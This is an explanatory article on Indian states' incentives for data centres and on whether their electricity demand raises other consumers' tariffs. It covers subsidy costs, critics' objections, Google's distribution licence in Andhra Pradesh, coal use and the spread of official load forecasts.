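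Uttar Pradesh is aiming for 2 GW of data centre capacity and more than Rs 2 lakh crore of investment. Its government expects 7,500 long-term jobs, about 50,000 temporary ones during construction, and more at IT firms that set up nearby, according to Free Press Journal's *UP Approves Data Center Policy 2026 To Attract ₹2 Lakh Crore Investment* (2026). The long-term figure is fewer than four jobs per megawatt, or one for about every Rs 27 crore invested. The states' case therefore has to rest mainly on taxes and on the businesses that data centres attract.

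But the states give much of the tax back. Dasgupta, Basu and Ambasht report in *Gujarat's Bets on Data Center Opportunity* that Gujarat refunds its share of the goods and services tax on machinery and buildings for eight years and on eligible services for 20 years. The state also charges no stamp duty on land and refunds the duty on electricity. Much of the direct revenue would arrive only in the late 2040s. Until then, the state would depend on the taxes that suppliers and workers pay.

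It is also unclear how many projects the incentives attract. KPMG (2026) reports that new projects are moving to smaller cities because of land, better access to power and state incentives, yet about 90% of existing capacity is in and around Bengaluru, Chennai, Delhi and Mumbai. Neshwin Rodrigues of the energy research group Ember told Financial Express that no state "wins on everything". Maharashtra has the undersea cables that land at Navi Mumbai, for example, while Karnataka has a cooler climate that lowers the cost of cooling, and a subsidy can't move either advantage to another state.

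Reliance Industries announced a 168 MW data centre for Meta at Jamnagar, in Gujarat, a month before the state launched its policy, though the company may have had a good idea of what to expect. According to NDTV's *Inside Gujarat's Plan To Build The World's Largest Data Centre City*, deputy chief minister Harsh Sanghavi said that investors already wanted more than twice the planned capacity at Dholera, the industrial city that Gujarat is promoting for data centres. He meant this as a sign of success, but it could equally mean that Gujarat is offering investors more than it needs to.

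Proposals are also a poor measure of what companies will build. Uttar Pradesh aimed for 250 MW under its 2021 policy. By June 2025 it had proposals for 644 MW, but only 101 MW was running, according to Aaj Tak's *यूपी की नई डेटा सेंटर पॉलिसी में निवेशकों को क्या मिलेगा*. Maharashtra has a pipeline of 23.8 GW, more than twice Mint's forecast for the whole country by the end of the decade. A state that plans its power purchases around such figures could contract for electricity that nobody uses.

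### Four offers compared

Some states pay data centres a subsidy for each unit of electricity they use. Some waive or refund electricity duty, a state tax on consumption. Others reduce transmission charges, which pay for the high-voltage lines, and wheeling charges, which pay for the discom's local wires. Data centres also want a second grid connection, so that a fault on one line doesn't shut them down.

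The table compares Gujarat, Maharashtra, Uttar Pradesh and Andhra Pradesh, using accounts by Financial Express, Dasgupta and colleagues, and Aaj Tak, as well as a list of incentives from the Uttar Pradesh government. Uttar Pradesh's cabinet approved the state's draft policy on 6 July 2026, and the Uttar Pradesh government (2026) issued the full text in August. A dash means these sources mention no such term.

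| | Gujarat | Maharashtra | Uttar Pradesh | Andhra Pradesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy per unit | Rs 1 for 20 years | Rs 1 for 10 or 20 years | — | — |
| Electricity duty | Full refund for 20 years | — | Full waiver for 10 years | — |
| Transmission and wheeling charges | No special discount | — | 50% off power sold and 75% off power bought within the state for 25 years; up to 100% off for some renewable power | Case by case |
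| Second grid connection | State arranges two independent feeders | — | State refunds the cheaper of two lines for the first eight parks or 2 GW | Case by case |
| Renewable share | At least 51% | At least 51% | Target of 50% at new sites by 2030 | — |
| Who qualifies | 150 MW or more | Rs 30,000 crore for 10 years of subsidy, Rs 60,000 crore for 20 | Parks of 40 MW or more; smaller units for some terms | Above 50 MW or Rs 5,000 crore for tailored support |

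Andhra Pradesh also offers industrial power tariffs. Its offer looks the least generous of the four on paper, yet the state won Google's $15 billion project at Visakhapatnam, and Rodrigues considers its recent push the most aggressive. It negotiates much of its support project by project, which P Bharathi, who heads Gujarat's science and technology department, contrasted with her own state's published terms. Negotiating this way lets a state pay only what each investor requires, but the public can't add up the total cost until the government discloses each deal.

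The neighbouring states of Gujarat and Maharashtra offer developers similar terms. In October 2024, Maharashtra planned three parks around Mumbai that had to use only green power for their core operations. In June 2026 it raised the number to 20 and opened the scheme to the whole state, according to the International Bar Association's *Green data centres in India*. It also lowered the required green share to 51%. Weeks later, Gujarat launched its policy with the same green share and the same subsidy of Rs 1 a unit. Both states also subsidise interest on loans by up to 4%, capped at Rs 25 crore a year.

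When both states pay the one-rupee incentive, it gives developers no reason to choose one state over the other. Neither state can easily withdraw it alone, though both would save money if they withdrew it together. Anand Kulkarni of the rating agency Crisil told Financial Express that such benefits were becoming "baseline expectations".

### The cost of a rupee a unit

A subsidy of Rs 1 a unit is about 9% of the Rs 10.71 a unit that large industry pays in Maharashtra. For a data centre with a load of 1 GW that runs at 80% of that level on average, the annual cost to the state is:

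1 million kilowatts × 0.8 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7 billion units

7 billion units × Rs 1 = Rs 7 billion, or Rs 700 crore

The subsidy would total Rs 14,000 crore over 20 years. At a discount rate of 8%, those payments are worth about Rs 6,900 crore at the start. If Gujarat met its 7.5 GW target and every site ran this way, the subsidy would cost about Rs 5,250 crore a year, or Rs 1.05 lakh crore over 20 years, which is more than a sixth of the investment the state hopes to attract.

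At Uttar Pradesh's expected ratio of jobs to capacity, a 1 GW site would provide about 3,750 permanent jobs. The rupee subsidy would cost almost Rs 19 lakh (Rs 1.9 million) per job each year, not counting the other incentives. This isn't a full account of costs and benefits, because the state would also gain from construction and from spending at local firms.

Gujarat limits its exposure by capping a project's total incentives at 75% of eligible investment and spreading the payments over 20 years, with no more than 5% of the total paid in any one year. Eligible investment excludes land and semiconductor chips, according to India Briefing, and chips can account for much of the cost of an AI data centre.

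Uttar Pradesh's earlier projects give a rough idea of whether the cap would reduce the Rs 14,000 crore electricity subsidy. They involved investment of about Rs 21,300 crore for 644 MW of proposed capacity, or Rs 33,000 crore per gigawatt. If all Rs 33,000 crore were eligible in Gujarat, the cap would be about Rs 25,000 crore. The electricity subsidy would fit under the cap but use more than half of it, leaving less room for the tax refunds.

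Gujarat pays a subsidy of one rupee on each unit of electricity a data centre consumes, including the units that run the cooling. A site with a power usage effectiveness of 1.6 would therefore collect 23% more subsidy than one at 1.3 for the same computing. This weakens the incentive to save power, though no operator would waste power to earn the subsidy, since each extra unit still costs far more than one rupee.

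#### Which concessions could reach other bills

For Prasada's aim, who bears the cost matters more than its size. If a state pays the one-rupee tariff subsidy from its budget, as the law requires, the cost falls on taxpayers and doesn't affect other customers' tariffs. The same is true of an exemption from electricity duty, because the duty was never the discom's income. When Uttar Pradesh refunds a developer for a second power line, the state's IT department pays.

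Discounts on transmission and wheeling are riskier for other customers. The owners of the wires still have to maintain them and repay their loans. If the state doesn't compensate them for the lost charges, they will ask the state commission to let them recover the money from other customers. If the combined charge were 60 paise a unit, a 75% discount would be worth 45 paise, and a 1 GW site that used 7 billion units a year would save about Rs 315 crore annually. Over the 25 years that Uttar Pradesh promises, the saving would come to nearly Rs 7,900 crore.

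Andhra Pradesh's industrial tariffs could have a similar effect. If a data centre pays the industrial rate instead of the commercial one, the discom loses the difference. Each rupee of difference in the rate costs it another Rs 700 crore a year for a 1 GW site. The discom might still earn more from the site than it spends serving it, but it would have less left to hold down other tariffs unless the state made up the loss.

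States therefore have an incentive to offer the concessions that cost their budgets least, which are also the ones most likely to add to household bills. Developers have good reason to ask for these concessions. Rodrigues said the cross-subsidy surcharge can outweigh the benefit of a duty waiver for a data centre that buys renewable power through open access. At Maharashtra's maximum of about Rs 1.85 a unit, the surcharge would also exceed the Rs 1 subsidy. Tamil Nadu's framework partly addressed this complaint by halving open access charges.

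### What developers want from the Centre

Developers complain that state approvals are often slow. Tripathi and colleagues consulted 24 data centre operators, cloud companies, renewable energy developers and experts, and heard of delays in acquiring land, getting building and fire safety approvals, and connecting to the grid, even where a state had promised a single window for clearances. The researchers approached more than 100 people but could not interview any policymakers, so their paper is better evidence of what the industry wants than of who causes the delays.

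One national procedure would let a company prepare the same documents for every state and know in advance which approvals it needed and how long they should take. This is financially valuable to a firm that has ordered expensive chips but has no data centre ready to run them. MeitY has included simpler approvals in its renewed consultations on a national policy, according to EY's *India's data centers need policy coherence as much as capacity*.

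Developers also want terms that last. Uttar Pradesh's old policy expired on 27 January 2026 and the cabinet did not approve the new one until July, so for more than five months investors did not know what the state would offer. Gujarat promises subsidies for 20 years under a policy that runs for three, which leaves later governments to find most of the money. Kulkarni said stable benefits were critical over a data centre's life of 15 to 20 years.

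Most of the people Tripathi and colleagues consulted wanted a national framework for green data centres alongside the state policies. Developers would benefit from uniform procedures, but they have less reason to want uniform subsidies, because they gain when states compete to offer larger ones.

Faster paperwork would not remove every delay. Ashish Mittal of the consultancy Crisil Intelligence lists grid connections, suitable sites and water among the industry's main obstacles and wants more support from the states, according to webindia123's *Grid connectivity, land and water availability key hurdles for India's data centre* (2026). India may also be faster than its developers' complaints suggest. Dwivedi said the country could supply a new data centre with a gigawatt of clean power within two or three years, while many developed markets would need six to eight.

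#### Steady demand and private supply

The industry's case on tariffs starts with data centres' steady demand. A power line costs about the same to build and maintain however much electricity it carries. A 1 MW connection that runs at 80% of capacity carries twice as much electricity as one that runs at 40%, so it brings in twice as much from any charge per unit. Where the grid has spare capacity, a new data centre can help pay for lines that other customers already need. The argument is much weaker if the grid company has to build new lines for the data centre.

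Large data centres can also arrange some of their own supply. Yotta, an Indian operator, invests in dedicated distribution equipment and signs long-term contracts for renewable energy, according to Financial Express' *Reality check for data centres*. Renewable power covers the whole operating load of its data centre in Greater Noida and about 80% at one in Navi Mumbai. Renewable energy developers told Tripathi and colleagues that about 80% was feasible with batteries and a mix of solar and wind farms in different regions. The remaining 20% must come from other sources, and a site is most likely to need it when solar and wind output is also low for other users.

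Gujarat may go further and help a developer or its infrastructure partner apply for a distribution licence. The licence would make the holder a small discom, able to buy power in bulk and run the local wires itself. The existing discom would not have the site as a customer, as with captive power.

### Amazon's separate connection

Amazon makes the most direct promise to nearby residents. It is building a data centre in Thane, near Mumbai, as part of a planned $21 billion investment in AI infrastructure in India by 2030. Residents have protested, partly because they fear for their power supply. Amazon replied that the site "will not draw electricity from the local distribution network" that serves homes, shops and businesses. It will instead connect to the high-voltage transmission grid through a dedicated substation, which Amazon says it set up in coordination with the utility. For India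 as a whole, Amazon says only that it uses such substations "wherever possible".

A data centre with its own substation bypasses the discom's local wires, so it doesn't overload the transformers and cables in the surrounding streets, which would otherwise be a reasonable fear. If Amazon also paid for the substation, the neighbours don't bear that cost.

But the grid that feeds Amazon's substation also feeds the discom's, so the same power stations have to meet the demand of both at eight in the evening. A large new load may bring more expensive plants into use. Grid companies may also have to strengthen the lines that carry power to Mumbai and recover the cost from everyone who uses them. This happened in Ireland, where household bills rose partly to pay for grid upgrades that mostly benefited data centres, according to Infrastructure Today's *Managing India’s Data Centre Surge*.

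Who pays for the power at Thane depends partly on who sells it, which Amazon doesn't say. If the discom supplies it, the cost of the extra power is pooled with the cost of power for homes. If Amazon buys directly from a generator, the discom avoids that cost, but the site still relies on shared lines and on spare power stations for the hours when the generator can't deliver.

Amazon plans to use recycled sewage water for cooling at some of its newest sites around Mumbai and Hyderabad. It says this will leave more power for other consumers nearby, which acknowledges that its demand affects them. By the same reasoning, the Thane site will need more electricity because its cooling system will use no water, although this helps to answer residents' worries about water.

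Sharad Agarwal, who heads Sify Infinit Spaces, which runs 14 data centres, said in September that he would never build one in a residential area. He warned that data centres near homes risk being "starved" of power and water in a shortage, according to Arab News' *Modi wants India to power the AI age. Residents are pushing back*. He evidently expects homes to be supplied first. That should reassure residents about blackouts, but they could still pay more for electricity.

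Amazon also points to its investment in 53 solar and wind projects in India, which can generate more than 4 billion units a year. That is a little over half of what the 1 GW data centre in the earlier example would use. New solar and wind generation can relieve the grid and reduce the need for coal. However, the annual total doesn't show how much of the power arrives in the evening, and Amazon gives no comparable figure for what its Indian data centres consume.

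## The critics' case

Prasada's announcement followed months of protest. In July 2026, hundreds of residents formed a human chain in Thane against Amazon's data centre, according to The Indian Express' *The rise against data centres*. In Andhra Pradesh, where Google is building a data centre at Visakhapatnam, activists want a moratorium on new data centres until independent studies of their effects are public, The New Indian Express' *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026) reported three days before the announcement.

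Power engineers, a human rights group, former officials and energy analysts have joined the residents and made the more detailed arguments about electricity, only some of which concern tariffs.

### First call in a shortage

Residents near the Thane site say outages are already frequent in summer, and they expect a data centre that draws 422 MW to make them worse. M. Rajshekhar, an independent energy reporter, makes the argument more generally in *The Looming Energy and Water Burden of India’s Data Centres* (The India Forum, 2026). He writes that Telangana has promised to exempt data centres from load shedding, so any shortage will fall on other users.

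Suppose a city needs 1,000 MW and is 100 MW short all day. If the distribution company rotates the cuts evenly, everyone loses power for 10% of the day, or 2.4 hours. If data centres that are exempt from cuts account for 300 MW of the demand, the remaining customers absorb the whole shortage and lose power for about 3.4 hours each.

The Telangana government's investment website, Invest Telangana, lists exemption from "statutory power cuts" among the benefits of treating data centres as an essential service, in *Industry outlook, Opportunity in Telangana*. The Ministry of Electronics & Information Technology proposed a similar status for the whole country in its draft *Data Centre Policy 2020* (2020). The draft proposed bringing data centres under the Essential Services Maintenance Act of 1968 so that they could keep running "even during times of calamities or crisis". Maharashtra later adopted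 the idea, according to India Briefing's *Maharashtra’s IT-ITeS Policy 2023*.

Calling data centres essential under the 1968 Act would give them no claim on scarce electricity, because the Act mainly lets the government ban strikes. A data centre gets priority for power only where a state adds it, as Telangana has. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, thought this part of the draft might go too far. The group's *Ensuring security and the protection of privacy in data centres* found no sufficient argument for calling data centres essential and pointed out that the Act curbs employees' freedom of expression and allows arrest without a warrant.

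The Centre has not answered this objection directly. The Central Electricity Authority's draft connection standards would require large users to take part in load shedding when the grid is close to failing. But discoms also schedule cuts when they have too little power to sell, and a state might exempt data centres from those cuts while still following the standards.

Data centres can get through a power cut more easily than homes can. Amazon plans 193 diesel generators at Thane. Running them in a shortage would free power for other customers, but would expose neighbours to noise and smoke. A state commission could find out who loses supply by comparing a summer's interruptions on the lines that serve data centres with those on nearby residential lines.

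### Discounts for companies that can pay

S. Krishnan of MeitY said data centres could afford premium rates for electricity. Andhra Pradesh has nonetheless offered Google and Reliance a discount of Rs 1 a unit for 15 years, according to The India Forum. Critics see no reason for taxpayers to pay part of the power bill of some of the world's richest companies. E.A.S. Sarma, a former senior central government official, objects to the Centre's tax holiday as well. He argues in *Tax holidays for foreign data centres is not in public interest* (2026) that it discourages India from developing its own AI and data processing. He also complains that states are rushing ahead while MeitY's 2020 draft remains unfinished.

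Companies have asked for more concessions than they received. In a submission to the telecom regulator, Adani, now Google's partner at Visakhapatnam, sought a subsidy of Rs 2 a unit for 25 years (Adani, 2022). It also asked for a separate tariff class for data centres and full exemption from transmission charges, wheeling charges and the cross-subsidy surcharge on renewable power.

Andhra Pradesh has defended its offer to Google as similar to those of other states. Officials in neighbouring Karnataka disagreed, according to The News Minute's *Inside the subsidies for Google’s Vizag data centre amid Andhra-Karnataka spar*. Karnataka exempts data centres from electricity duty for five years and caps its refund on green power at Rs 1.25 crore. At Rs 1 a unit, a 1 GW site running at 80% capacity would receive that amount from Andhra Pradesh in about 16 hours.

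Whether the money was wasted depends on whether Google would have come for less. Only the offers it received from other states could show that, so the difference in generosity doesn't settle the question. *Data Centres Test India's Energy Discipline* (2026), from the Bengaluru research institute CSTEP, proposes keeping the incentives but tying them to storage, flexible demand, renewable power and better efficiency.

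#### Few permanent jobs

Modi has defended the tax holiday by calling data centres "a massive job creator for our youth". Latha Jishnu, a columnist for the environmental magazine Down To Earth, calls this misleading. She writes that a hyperscale site needs only "a few dozen" technicians and engineers once it is running (Jishnu, 2026, *Global resistance to AI data centres hardens*).

Uttar Pradesh's forecast of 7,500 long-term jobs from 2 GW is far higher, but the two figures may cover different groups of workers. Guards, cleaners and maintenance crews often work for contractors, so a count of the operator's own staff would exclude them. Aryan reported that MeitY's 2025 draft would make tax exemptions depend on employment targets, which partly answers the critics. The targets would mean little unless companies published how many people, including contractors, work at each site a year or two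 after it opens. The disagreement is mostly about the number of jobs, since even Krishnan accepts that data centres create few.

### Google's own distribution licence

In April 2026, Andhra Pradesh went beyond a discount by creating a "deemed distribution licence", which lets a large data centre act as its own distribution company (discom), and approved one for Google. A single developer qualifies with a connected load of at least 300 MW, which can be spread across several sites. The state says data centres have specialised needs in buying and distributing power, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Andhra Pradesh government grants power distribution licence to Google’s data centre* (2026).

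The All India Power Engineers Federation (AIPEF) wants the state to withdraw the licence. In its resolution, AIPEF (2026), it argues that Google will avoid the normal tariff and the cross-subsidy surcharge, and that ordinary consumers and state governments will have to make up the lost revenue. The Human Rights Forum, a group active in Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, agrees and also objects on legal grounds. It argues in *AP Govt’s Data Center Deemed Distribution Licence Policy (DDL) is Legally Unsustainable* that distribution means supplying consumers, and that the Supreme Court has refused the benefits of a deemed licence to a company that used the power itself.

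AIPEF expects the site to use 11.4 billion units a year, assuming that it draws its full 1.3 GW every hour. At Maharashtra's maximum surcharge of about Rs 1.85 a unit, Google would owe around Rs 2,100 crore annually, or about Rs 1,700 crore if the site ran at 80% of full power. Either sum is several times the Rs 373 crore that Andhra Pradesh expects from its surcharge and a related grid charge in 2026-27.

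Even without the licence, Google might not have paid the surcharge, because it could have taken a stake in a captive plant, which the Electricity Act already exempts. Other consumers lose the full surcharge only if Google would otherwise have bought power from an outside generator through ordinary open access. If Google would have been a regular customer of the distribution company, they lose whatever it would have paid above the cost of supplying it. Neither Google nor the state has said which arrangement Google would have chosen.

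### Loads and contracts out of public view

AIPEF also complains that the state approved Google's project without a public assessment of the power stations and lines it will need or its effect on tariffs. The federation estimates that the state's transmission company may have to spend Rs 500 crore to Rs 700 crore, possibly more, and asks who will pay. Even the higher figure is only about 1% of what Andhra Pradesh's discoms will spend in 2026-27, and the transmission company would recover it over many years. The cost of generation matters more, but less information about it is public.

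The Centre doesn't seem to have a full picture either. According to ThePrint's *India data centres consume Himachal-sized chunk of power, set to match Jharkhand*, the top civil servant at MeitY told a parliamentary committee that data centres were drawing 1,020 MW and would need twice that within two years, but that there was no plan yet for sourcing the power. The power ministry had been more confident, saying in an answer published by the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament, that the renewable power joining the national grid would also meet data centres' demand.

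Official forecasts of data centre demand have changed quickly. In December 2025, a junior power minister put it at 13.56 GW by 2031-32, according to KNN India's *Data Centres Consume 1 GW Power, Demand Seen Rising Over 13 GW* (2025). By August 2026 the Central Electricity Authority was allowing for up to 17 GW, and in September The India Forum reported that the power ministry's estimates reached 26.3 GW. The later figures are upper limits, so they aren't strictly comparable with the first.

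The critics' figures also have problems. Stop Dirty Data Centers' campaign page, *Oppose Setting up of 6.5 GW AI Data Centers in Visakhapatnam*, gives 6.5 GW in its title, 8 GW in its table of projects and 8.7 GW in its notes. The page claims that the projects could use as much electricity as all of Andhra Pradesh uses now, but this assumes that every one of them opens. The table lists only about 2.5 GW as under construction. An executive at an AI firm in Delhi told Rajshekhar that companies might announce 100 MW but build only 10 MW until demand filled it.

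A discom that relies on the high demand figures may contract for power that nobody uses. If it relies on the low ones, it may have to buy evening power on the market, where prices can reach the cap of Rs 10 a unit, compared with about Rs 1.5 in sunny hours, according to Down To Earth's *Heatwaves, rooftop solar and data centres force rethink of India’s power sector* (2026).

Some information is already disclosed. Amazon doesn't say who will sell it power at Thane, but the site's environmental impact assessment names MSEDCL, The Indian Express reported. If MSEDCL is the supplier, the cost of Amazon's power would be pooled with the cost of power for homes, despite the separate substation.

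Amazon responds to criticism by noting that its environmental clearances are on a government website. Those documents give the site's load and supplier, but a commission trying to protect other customers would also need the price, the contract length, how much the site's demand will rise each year and the penalty for leaving early. Companies may have good commercial reasons to keep prices confidential, but those reasons hardly apply to the expected load, which planners need and which AIPEF wants Andhra Pradesh to publish as part of a full study of the project.

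### Coal after dark

Two old coal plants that supply Mumbai are the critics' best example. Tata's plant at Trombay and Adani's at Dahanu were due to close in 2024, but the government let them stay open after Tata argued that demand was growing too fast. The journalist Sushmita (2025), in *‘Dirty Energy Empire’*, found that data centres were the largest factor Tata cited, and that Adani expected them to cause most of the new demand. In *Mumbai’s Data Center Dreams Run on Coal and Inequality* (2025), she reported that Adani's distribution company attributed 354 MW, more than half of its forecast growth, to proposed data centres.

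These forecasts came from companies that wanted to keep their plants running, so they are weaker evidence than they look. Leaked figures that Sushmita obtained show that Amazon's data centres in Mumbai used about 625 million units in 2023, an average of 71 MW, in a city whose peak demand has since reached about 4,500 MW. Amazon denied causing Mumbai's emissions problems and cited its 53 solar and wind projects, which can generate more than six times as much in a year. That margin will soon shrink, because the Thane site alone would use 3.7 billion units a year at its full 422 MW, nearly as much as those projects generate.

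Mumbai generates only about 1,800 MW locally and imports the rest of its power, so its need for the two plants depends heavily on the transmission lines into the city. In June 2026, a Tata Power executive said the company's dependence on coal was falling and that a major review would follow after 2029 (New Kerala, 2026). If enough new lines open and the plants still run as much, the case against data centres will be stronger.

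Nationally, there is little evidence so far that data centres are keeping coal plants open. Coal and lignite supplied about 70% of India's electricity in April to June 2026, and coal generation grew by 9%, according to CREA's *Q1 2026-27 India Energy Snapshot* (2026). That growth was roughly 30 billion units (kWh). At about 1 GW, all the country's data centres would have used little more than 2 billion units in those three months.

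Analysts worry about the next few years. Aman Malik and Sabarish Elango of the Council on Energy, Environment and Water (CEEW), a research institute, report that data centres' electricity demand is projected to rise nearly fivefold by 2030. In *Why India must plan for AI data centres’ energy and water footprint* (2026), they warn that concentrated demand around the clock could strain local grids and slow the move away from coal. Comparing that demand with total installed capacity understates the problem, because about half the capacity is renewable and much of it produces nothing at night. The News Minute's *Are India’s net zero targets and AI ambitions on a collision course?* puts 10 GW of data centres at about 6% of the supply India can depend on at all hours, rather than the usual figure of 2% of total capacity.

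Batteries could change this, but India had only about 7.5 GWh of them in operation in May 2026, according to CREA, enough to run 10 GW of data centres for 45 minutes. No national rule requires data centres to buy renewable power, as Vibhuti Garg of IEEFA told Sushmita, although some states set a minimum share.

The government can point to 2025, when coal generation fell by nearly 3%. CarbonCopy's *Clean Energy Growth Cuts India’s Coal Power Generation by 3% in 2025* (2026) cites an estimate, by the researchers who reported that fall, that about 50 GW of new clean capacity a year would cover the growth in India's demand for the rest of the decade. On Agarwal's figures, India added slightly more than that in the year to November 2026. The rise in coal use between April and June may therefore be due more to the weather than to a lasting shortage of clean power. A better test would be to compare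 coal generation between sunset and sunrise, as data centres open, with the amount of stored solar power reaching the grid in the same hours.

The aim of cheaper bills can conflict with the aim of cleaner air. Many discoms have decades-long coal contracts that include fixed charges. Ember found that coal power costing Rs 4.78 a unit at normal use can rise to about Rs 6 when a plant is underused, according to Down To Earth's *Renewables gain ground as coal feels the squeeze in India’s power sector*. A data centre that buys power all night could increase such a plant's use and lower its cost per unit. This argument applies to existing plants. For new ones, Ember's *Adding coal beyond the National Electricity Plan 2032 targets is uneconomical* favours renewable power with storage.

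### Water, noise and land

If the Centre kept data centres from raising tariffs, it would answer the engineers' objections about the cost of Google's lines and the lost surcharge. But taxpayers would still fund the states' discounts, and people in Mahul, the Mumbai district around Tata's plant, would still breathe the plant's smoke.

Water is the largest objection unrelated to electricity bills. S&P Global estimates that between 60% and 80% of Indian data centres could face high water stress this decade, Reuters reported. Amazon and Google both say they will avoid water cooling at their disputed sites. Nara Lokesh, Andhra Pradesh's IT minister, says the state can divert water from the Godavari river that now flows into the sea, according to The News Minute's *Nara Lokesh defends data centres, says can’t compare US and India*. Neither reply addresses the sites' locations. One of Google's sites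 is about 120 metres from a nearly dry reservoir that used to supply Visakhapatnam, according to The News Minute's *At Vizag people’s convention on AI data centres*, and two are close to a wildlife sanctuary with leopards.

In Thane, neighbours fear heat and generator noise, which Amazon says will stay within legal limits. Jatin Kothare, a resident active in the protests, told The Indian Express that they oppose the location, not data centres themselves. According to Sushmita, Maharashtra's 2023 policy permits data centres even in residential, green and no-development zones, so addressing the residents' objection would require a change in the state's planning rules, regardless of what happens to their tariffs.

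## Whether data centres raise or lower other consumers' tariffs

Developers say that a data centre's steady demand helps to pay for the grid, while critics say that households will pay for the data centre. Either can happen, depending on how much the data centre adds to the discom's costs and how much it pays. Both amounts differ from site to site.

### A test for any data centre

Suppose a discom sells U units a year to its existing customers and has yearly costs of C. If tariffs exactly cover costs, those customers pay an average of C ÷ U for each unit. A data centre then adds an amount A to the yearly costs and pays the discom R. The existing customers have to cover the rest, so their new average tariff is (C + A − R) ÷ U. Subtracting the old average leaves:

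change in others' average tariff = (A − R) ÷ U

This is the added yearly cost minus what the data centre pays, all divided by the units everyone else uses. The original cost C cancels out, so the test is the same for low-cost and high-cost discoms.

The added cost of serving a data centre includes its power and the yearly cost of new lines and substations (maintenance, loan repayments and the owner's permitted profit). It also includes any rise in the price of the power that the discom was already buying for other consumers.

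A hypothetical discom sells 10 billion units a year at an average of Rs 7 each, which covers its costs of Rs 70 billion (Rs 7,000 crore). It then gains a 100 MW data centre as a customer, which runs at 80% of full load and uses about 0.7 billion units a year. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| Rs billion a year | Good price, cheap power | Low price, costly power | Never opens |
|---|---|---|---|
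| Data centre pays | 5.6 (Rs 8 a unit) | 4.9 (Rs 7 a unit) | 0 |
| Its power costs | 3.5 (Rs 5 a unit) | 4.9 (Rs 7 a unit) | 1.4 in fixed charges |
| New grid costs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cost minus payment | −1.6 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| Effect on others, per unit | 16 paise less | 10 paise more | 24 paise more |

When the data centre pays a good price and power is cheap, its payments exceed the cost of supplying it by Rs 1.6 billion. If the commission passes all of that on to other consumers, a home that uses 100 units a month saves Rs 16 a month.

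In the case with a low price and costly power, the data centre pays Rs 7 a unit, the same average price as everyone else, but its power and lines cost Rs 8.43 a unit, so other customers' tariffs rise by 10 paise. If the Rs 7 is a tariff of Rs 8 with a discount of Rs 1, and the state refunds the discount to the discom, other customers pay only 3 paise more and taxpayers cover the remaining Rs 0.7 billion of the shortfall.

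A data centre that never opens does the most harm to other consumers, because the discom has already built the lines and signed contracts for the power but receives no revenue from the data centre. The discom could reduce the loss by selling the spare power in the evening or connecting another customer to the lines. Other consumers bear the remaining loss unless a contract makes the developer pay.

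Many data centres will take years to fill after they open. In a favourable case, where the discom buys power at Rs 5 a unit and sells it to the data centre for Rs 3 more, the site needs to draw only about 19 MW on average to cover the annual grid cost of Rs 0.5 billion. This assumes the discom pays only for the power it uses. If Rs 2 of the Rs 5 were a fixed charge on the full contracted amount, the site would need to draw about 43 MW on average before other customers broke even.

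The average cost of supply, which commissions publish, can't replace this test. It includes the data centre's own units, so it can fall even when the data centre raises other customers' tariffs. Suppose the data centre costs Rs 6 a unit to serve, including its lines, and pays Rs 5.50. The discom's average cost falls from Rs 7 to about Rs 6.93, but other customers have to pay 3.5 paise a unit more.

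The test also gives only an average for the other customers. If farms and small households used half of these customers' units and the commission shielded them from the increase, an average rise of 10 paise per unit would mean a rise of 20 paise per unit for the rest.

### How much load to plan for

A discom must commit to lines and power contracts before it knows whether a data centre will open, so a poor forecast alone can raise tariffs. Within a single year, the government's forecasts for 2031-32 have ranged from under 14 GW to over 26 GW. India had about 1.6 GW of data centre capacity in August 2026.

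| Date | Forecast for 2031-32 | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 13.56 GW | The power ministry's planning estimate |
| July 2026 | 26.3 GW of additional load | Projects proposed to states |
| August 2026 | Up to 17 GW | Projects that have applied for a grid connection |
| Reported on 4 December 2026 | 13.6 GW | The March estimate again |

Prasada gave Parliament the March figure in a written reply, according to PSU Watch's *Electricity demand from data centres to reach 13.56 GW by 2031-32*. In July the junior power minister, Shripad Naik, told Parliament to expect "an additional load of 26.3 GW", according to Business Standard's *AI data centres to add 26.3 GW to India's power demand*.

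The Indian Express' *AI data centres to add 26.3 GW load by 2031-32* reported ministry officials' explanation that the new figure, which covers 11 states, was based on the projects that states had received. Demand had not doubled in four months. Developers had applied for grid connections for about 17 GW of the 26.3 GW and had not yet applied for the other 9.3 GW, according to Financial Express' *India's power demand rises as data centres seek 26.3 GW*. The Central Electricity Authority's August figure of up to 17 GW probably came from those applications.

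The December figure of 13.6 GW is probably out of date, not a downward revision. Business Standard took it from a parliamentary committee's report whose figures for new power stations stop at the end of January 2026. The ministry also told the committee that the load would reach only 16.4 GW by 2040. That would mean growth of 12 GW in about six years, then less than 3 GW in the next eight, which is hard to reconcile with the proposals states have since received.

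An application for a grid connection is better evidence than a press release that a data centre will be built, but it isn't a guarantee. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that several developers may request connections at competing sites to serve the same expected demand, and several regions may then include that demand in their plans. India's states compete for the same companies, so the national total could easily count some projects twice.

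Ghanshyam Prasad, who chairs the Central Electricity Authority, played down the uncertainty the day after Prasada's speech. He said that even 24 to 26 GW would be a small share of total demand and that planners had already included it in their projections, according to webindia123's *India's data-centre capacity may surge to 2426 GW* (2026). But Mint's *Govt projects 26 GW of power demand from data centres by FY32* reported that the official survey of future demand was still under way and that the National Electricity Plan that will use it is not due until March 2027.

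#### Load and consumption

Mint reported Karandikar's estimate for NITI Aayog as 1% to 2% of the electricity India consumes. The other forecasts are of load in gigawatts, so comparing them with this estimate requires an assumption about how fully the data centres will run.

If India reaches the power ministry's goal of 2,000 kilowatt-hours a person in 2030, it will use roughly 3,000 terawatt-hours a year. Data centres with 13.56 GW of capacity would use 59 terawatt-hours, or 2% of that total, if they ran at half capacity on average. At 80% of capacity, they would use 95 terawatt-hours, or a little over 3%. For 26.3 GW, the shares would be about 4% and 6%. Total consumption should be somewhat higher by 2031-32, which would lower these percentages a little.

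Karandikar's upper figure therefore fits the lowest of the load forecasts, and only if the data centres run at half capacity. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects a much larger share, 7% of India's electricity use by 2040, according to The Indian Express. It forecasts that data centres' use will grow 20-fold, from 10 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 200. But 200 terawatt-hours would be 7% only if the whole country used about 2,900 in 2040, less than the power ministry is aiming for in 2030.

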